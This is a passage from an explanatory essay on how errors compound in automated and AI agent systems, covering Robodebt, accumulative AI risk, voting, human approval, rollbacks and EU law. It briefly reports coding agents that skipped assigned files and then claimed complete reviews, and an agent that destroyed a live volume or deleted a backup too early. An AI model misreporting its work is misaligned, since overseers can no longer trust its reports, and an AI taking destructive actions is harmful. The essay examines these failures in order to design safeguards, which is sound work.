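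The Berkeley remedies may be harder to apply to AI agents, because they depend on people having time to notice a problem and step in. Perrow's theory suggests adding slack instead, and the five-second pause in 2010 shows that a small amount can be enough.

### A gradual route to catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI might cause one. On the decisive hypothesis, it happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system escapes human control. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. (The word here refers to damage that builds up, not to the growing chance of at least one error in a long run.)

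Kasirzadeh describes this process in stages. A small fault spreads through connected systems, later systems amplify it, and past some threshold the whole network changes abruptly. A thought experiment set in 2040 combines fake news that nobody can distinguish from real news, attacks through household devices, mass surveillance, and automation that has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to manage mass unemployment.

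The scenario shows how a catastrophe could occur without any single disastrous error, but not that one is likely. Much of the harm in it comes from criminals and governments that misuse AI on purpose, so it is only partly about compounding errors. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which small emissions add up, but the comparison holds only if the damage lasts. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, whereas people can often repair an institution or replace a faulty program. A society that suffers seven disruptions a year can stay healthy indefinitely if it can repair eight, but if it can repair only six, the damage grows every year.

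### Which assumptions decide the disagreement?

Whether an error stays local depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If the average is R, and R is below 1, a single fault leads on average to 1 / (1 − R) failures in total, including the first. That makes 2 failures if R is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. If R is above 1, the failures can keep multiplying until something stops them. Sceptics who expect most errors to stay local are assuming that R is well below 1, while people who fear a cascade think that shared models and automatic connections will raise it. Nobody has measured R for real networks of AI systems, and it probably varies greatly between settings such as office software and a stock exchange.

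Another objection is that people correct failures after they happen. The flash crash led to new safeguards, and the developer of a shared model can fix a fault for all users at once. But people can correct only the failures they notice. They will notice a crash or a textbook priced at $24 million, but they may never notice that a hiring program rejects the same good applicants everywhere. The first correction may also fail, as the Patriot standby rule did.

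No compounding error by AI is known to have caused a catastrophe, which is the sceptics' simplest argument. This counts against the highest estimates of the risk, but language models have been in wide use for only about four years. If the risk had been 50% a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would have been 6% (0.5⁴), but at 10% a year it would have been 66%. The record also comes from a period when people still reviewed much of what these systems did.

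How long that lasts depends partly on competition. Trading firms handed decisions to programs that act faster than any person, because slower firms lost money. If banks, hospitals and power companies face the same pressure, they may remove the delays that now give people time to notice a mistake. In the example of the blocked wages, a bank that waits an hour before acting on unusual payments could discover the faulty update before anyone goes unpaid, but it would also be slower than its rivals on days when nothing is wrong.

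## Which safeguards stop an early error from spreading?

Each safeguard works against only some errors, and it can also delay or overturn correct decisions. If a bank waits an hour before it blocks wage payments, the delay helps only if someone uses the time to check the payments against other evidence. A vote among several programs can remove their random errors but not a mistake they all make. A pause on debt collection lets the debtor still pay the rent, but it leaves a wrong debt on the books.

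### Safeguards in a government pipeline

Sending the evidence with the flag is often the easiest improvement. If the Dutch debt collectors had received the file behind a tick in the "1x1" box, they could have seen whether anyone had investigated the parent. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who could open the original records, corrected many scores that were too low. But evidence helps only if it is relevant to the question. Robodebt staff had the full tax data and still could not see the averaging error. Evidence also takes time to read, and sharing it can compromise privacy, since a payslip or medical note in a shared file may reach thousands of employees. An agency can limit this exposure by showing the evidence only to the people who decide, and a plain status such as "not yet investigated" to everyone else.

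An expiry date can remove an error even when nobody is looking for it. People stayed on the Dutch monitoring list for 4.8 years on average. If each entry had lapsed after a year unless an official renewed it on new evidence, the roughly 400 people investigators had cleared would have come off the list. Some real fraudsters would have come off too, and copies of the entry in other databases would need the same expiry date.

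Some flags should not expire automatically. Services Australia uses "vulnerability indicators" to record that a person is ill or homeless, for example. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that these never expire automatically, and that staff speak to the person before removing one. Suspicions can still expire automatically, because the agency may lose some money if one lapses by mistake, whereas losing a vulnerability indicator may lead to a sick person being penalised for not answering a letter.

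A fresh review before a heavy sanction takes more work. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, a second investigator who starts afresh reviews 1,930 cases. This spares 441 honest people a sanction, or one for every four or five reviews, but it also spares 144 fraudsters. The second investigator also needs a different source, such as the employer, to avoid repeating the first one's mistakes.

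The harm a decision can do should determine whether it gets a review. By that standard, the Dutch refusals of payment plans needed review by a second official more than the fines did.

Suspending recovery during a dispute doesn't reduce the number of wrong debts, but it reduces the risk that the harm from one will grow. Suppose someone disputes a debt of A$4,000 and the review takes six months. If the debt is right, waiting costs the government about A$100 at 5% interest. If it is wrong, collecting before the review ends could lead a family to lose its home. The cost to the government is somewhat higher than the interest alone, because some people will dispute valid debts to gain time and a few of them will no longer be able to pay when the review ends.

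This safeguard doesn't help people who don't dispute the debt, or who try to and fail. O'Brien and Chen report that Centrelink answered only 23% of calls in July and August 2023. They also want agencies to recall disputed debts from private collectors. A similar rule might have helped Ms G, whose Robodebt bill went to a collector after she had asked for an explanation.

Pausing a case for one person also does not stop a faulty method from affecting others. HR Career's *Audit reveals robodebt tail* describes an Ombudsman's finding that Services Australia kept collecting debts for months after November 2019, although it knew that many of them probably had no legal basis. BTW Media argues that a rule should be suspended once complaints, reversed decisions and tribunal rulings pass a set threshold. The tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017, so a threshold of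 20 such rulings would have stopped the method two and a half years before the government did. If the threshold were too low, a few mistaken rulings could halt a sound programme, so an agency would have to set it in proportion to the number of cases.

### What happened to the Royal Commission's recommendations

Four of the Commission's 57 recommendations bear directly on these safeguards. By autumn 2026 the government had completed at most one of them.

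| Recommendation | What the Commission asked for | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1 | Consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain explanations on websites, and rules and algorithms open to expert scrutiny | Government still consulting in September |
| 17.2 | Consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Still under way in March |
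| 18.1 | A comprehensive debt recovery policy, including no recovery during a review or dispute unless the law expressly allows it | New policy in place, but the rule on disputes apparently missing |
| 18.2 | Restore the six-year limit on recovering benefit debts | Still under way in March; no limit in force |

iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 in November 2023. But both were only to "consider" reform, so accepting them committed the government to very little. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), a public consultation on the framework ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, a year and a half after the consultation closed, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had assigned the Attorney-General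 to lead the framework's development.

On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would implement both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. It would require agencies to tell people when they had automated a decision, let humans override the result, and create a public register of automated systems. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making but only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites, which is a good reason for the register. The bill would also generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own framework.

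The evidence conflicts on whether recommendation 18.1 has been implemented. In late 2024 the minister counted 25 of 26 recommendations for Services Australia as implemented, according to HR Career's *Shorten lauds services shift*. The Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* lists a new debt management program, but the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) marks 18.1 as "ongoing". A likely explanation is that the program sets out general principles but not the rule on disputes. In Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, the welfare council ACOSS complained in 2025 that the agency still recovers debts by default while they are under review.

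Services Australia stopped using outside debt collectors in 2023, and people can pause their own repayments during a crisis. These changes are improvements, but people have to know they can ask for a pause. An automatic pause would protect everyone who disputes a debt.

The six-year limit in 18.2 would address the loss of evidence over time. Parliament removed the old limit in 2016, so a person may have to disprove a debt from a job they left a decade ago. Andrew Wilkie's *Centrelink's forever debts must end* (2025) points out that even the tax office asks people to keep records for only five years. Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, proposed an amendment that year to restore the limit. A later Australian Greens statement, *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*, still listed the limit as a broken promise. A limit would make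 the government write off some genuine debts, but it would also give officials a reason to check payments while people still have their payslips.

### Checking what an agent believes

An AI agent can often test a belief simply by looking. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply from Alex Turner could have opened the chat and seen that its message had gone to someone else. For the 95 failed runs they studied, Wang and colleagues judged which safeguards could have observed and reached the original error:

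| Safeguard | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| Goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 67% |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 40% |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules on permitted actions | 32% |
| Tests | 21% |

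The shares overlap because several safeguards could have acted on the same error. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, so the shares are not success rates. The list also doesn't show how often each safeguard would have interrupted a run that was going well.

Re-checking against the environment works best for plain facts, such as whether a file exists or a message went out. Wang and colleagues describe LongHorizon-Harness, a system that keeps a record of the task outside the model's context and updates it with verified facts before each planning decision. The system improved results on two benchmarks. Re-checking adds a step at every stage, and it won't reveal that a plan is bad.

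Asking an agent whether it has checked something is a poor substitute for verifying that it did. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap, so in more than half of all runs the review was incomplete and the user was not told.

A separate judge can help stop early errors from spreading, but its overall accuracy can be misleading. If an agent produces 100 results and ten are wrong, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. The useful measures are how many wrong results the judge accepts and how many good ones it rejects.

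Using a different model as the judge is not enough if both models read the same document. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on programs that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the programs exploited a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes.

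### Voting, and a million steps without an error

Voting can still remove random slips. In the simplest version, a model attempts each step three times, and the surrounding software takes the answer that at least two attempts agree on. A single attempt that is 99% accurate per step gets through 1,000 steps without an error only about 0.004% of the time. If the three attempts are independent, the vote can go wrong only when at least two of them do:

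3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate falls from one step in 100 to about three in 10,000, and the chance of 1,000 correct steps rises to 74%. That is a large gain for three times the cost. It shrinks quickly, however, if the attempts make some of their errors together:

| Share of errors that all attempts have in common | Success over 1,000 steps, three attempts | Success, unlimited attempts |
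|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% |
| 1% | 68% | 90% |
| 10% | 29% | 37% |
| Half | 0.6% | 0.7% |

When the attempts share half of their errors, they all fail together at one step in 200. Adding more attempts to the vote barely helps at those steps, because they make the same mistake. For example, running Robodebt's averaging formula three times would have produced the same wrong debts each time.

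*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test that the paper cites, leading models that had to produce all the moves themselves almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

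Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate task for a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The software kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

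1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If the model errs once in 1,000 moves, it has almost no chance of completing the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. The actual run made no errors and used more than three million calls to the model.

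Some errors were correlated even in this simple puzzle. The model was wrong about 10% of the time when its answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens, compared with about one time in 1,000 for shorter answers. The researchers therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers as signs of confusion. When they kept such answers, the first two votes were both wrong at many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

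The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each move depends only on the current position and the previous move, and has one right answer, so software can check whether two attempts match exactly. The researchers also knew all the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose the required lead before starting. In most office work, two good emails or plans are not identical, and several attempts may agree on the same bad plan.

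Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle and that they tested execution rather than the ability to find a strategy. A version that also decides how to divide the task had promising early results on multiplying large numbers. The experiment is strong evidence that long sequences need not fail if someone can divide the work into small steps with checkable answers.

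### Permissions and human approval

An agent's permissions limit how much damage a false belief can do. With staged permissions, an agent can only read files at first, then edit a test copy, and it gets access to live data only after doing well at the earlier stages. At PocketOS, a token that worked only on the test system would have made the agent's wrong guess harmless. Progent, a system that Wang and colleagues describe, checks each action against written rules. It can tighten an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them.

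Permissions don't stop an action that is allowed but mistaken. An agent that is allowed to email customers can still email the wrong one. An allowed action can also happen at the wrong time, as with the agent that deleted a backup too early, so a check must test the state of the system at the moment of the action.

Asking a person before every action covers more errors but uses up that person's attention. In the sample of tool calls that Anthropic studied, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. For every 1,000 calls, a person asked to approve only the irreversible actions would get about eight requests instead of 1,000. Suppose people catch 90% of dangerous mistakes when they get eight requests but only 30% when they get 1,000, because they start approving requests without reading them. Asking about every action would then let through seven times as many of those mistakes.

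Those catch rates are invented, and the evidence on approval fatigue is mostly indirect. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do. Fatigue may be one reason, but justified trust may be another. In a controlled study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault, so even an attentive reviewer may approve a mistake.

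The amount of review needed also depends on the system. In one benchmark, two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To make both 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In a separate study of 86 deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Intervening that often limits how far an error can spread, but a 500-step job checked every ten steps would need about 50 interruptions.

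Requiring approval only for irreversible actions is a better use of attention, but someone has to recognise which actions are irreversible. The PocketOS agent mistook a live volume for a test volume, so it would have had no reason to request approval. The company that stores the data can see that a volume is in live use, so it is better placed to require confirmation.

### Why a rollback cannot recall a payment

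A rollback works well for files and databases that the system controls, but less well for payments. Suppose an agent has to pay a plumber £500. At step 10 it copies the account number from an old invoice, although the plumber has since changed banks. It sends the money at step 12, and at step 15 the program crashes.

Restoring the agent to step 11 resets its notes but doesn't return the money, because the bank is a separate system. The notes now show the bill as unpaid, so the agent may pay it again, leaving £1,000 in the wrong account. Restoring the agent to step 9 doesn't help either if it reads the same old invoice and copies the same number. A fault in the plan or the instructions would also survive a restore, and 56 of the 95 failed runs had such a fault.

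Wang and colleagues cite a security study of five agent frameworks showing that an agent restored by a rollback could make a payment twice, bypass a malware check, or forward emails without permission. A safe rollback therefore needs a record, stored outside the agent's own memory, of every action that has already affected the outside world.

An idempotency key, a unique reference that lets a bank recognise a repeated request, can prevent a second payment. In one benchmark, adding a key to every action that changed data cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. But if the software calculates the key from the request's wording and the agent words its second request differently, the bank will treat the request as a new payment. The key should therefore come from something stable, such as the invoice number. If a bank doesn't accept keys, the agent should check the account before trying again.

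Delaying the payment is safer still. A system called Cordon puts outgoing actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking the whole sequence. In the example, the £500 would still be in the outbox when the program crashed. This applies the earlier argument for waiting before an irreversible act, and the drawback is again delay. The plumber is paid later, and any later step that needs the receipt has to wait too.

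Once the money has gone, the only remedy is a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one. Database researchers described this approach in 1987, under the name "sagas", for long transactions that a system cannot simply cancel. Planarian, a recent system for agents, records a compensating action for each change to an outside service and carries it out during a rollback. For the plumber's bill, the compensating action would be a refund request, which the owner of the wrong account might refuse. A second email can correct a false statement, but it cannot undo the disclosure of confidential information.

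Most of these tools were still research prototypes in 2026, and all of them depend on how outside services handle actions they have already accepted. Recovery can also do harm. In one experiment, the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others, so a system needs a way to decide when to intervene.

### Which stage does the law treat as the decision?

Legal safeguards usually apply to a "decision", so an organisation may avoid them by saying that its system only helps prepare for one. In Australia, for example, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) says a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision itself. A department that uses a system only to advise an official may not need that authority, even if the official nearly always agrees with the advice.

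Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar weakness, because it appears not to apply if a program produces a score and a person makes the final choice. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a contract or consent allows the decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

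The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to meet their payments and sells the scores to banks. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

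The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A narrower reading would have left the applicant without protection, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

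Under this ruling, the legal status of an early stage depends on what later stages do with its output. A fraud flag may count as the decision if investigators copy it, but probably doesn't if they examine each case from scratch. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. But the court didn't say what percentage counts as "strongly", and the agency that calculates a score may not know how its customers use it. Governments can still authorise automated decisions by law.

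The EU's AI Act lists high-risk systems by purpose, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A listed system that only does preparatory work can be exempt, but not if it profiles people. A learned risk score for individual claimants would therefore normally remain covered, unlike a fixed formula such as Robodebt's.

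Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties go further than requiring a human's signature, but they don't require proof that the people overseeing a system catch its errors.

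When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This could catch a careless mistake by one of them, but it would be less likely to catch a false match between people who look alike, because both reviewers would be looking at the same two pictures.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until the duties apply, a European claimant who wants to challenge a risk score has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.
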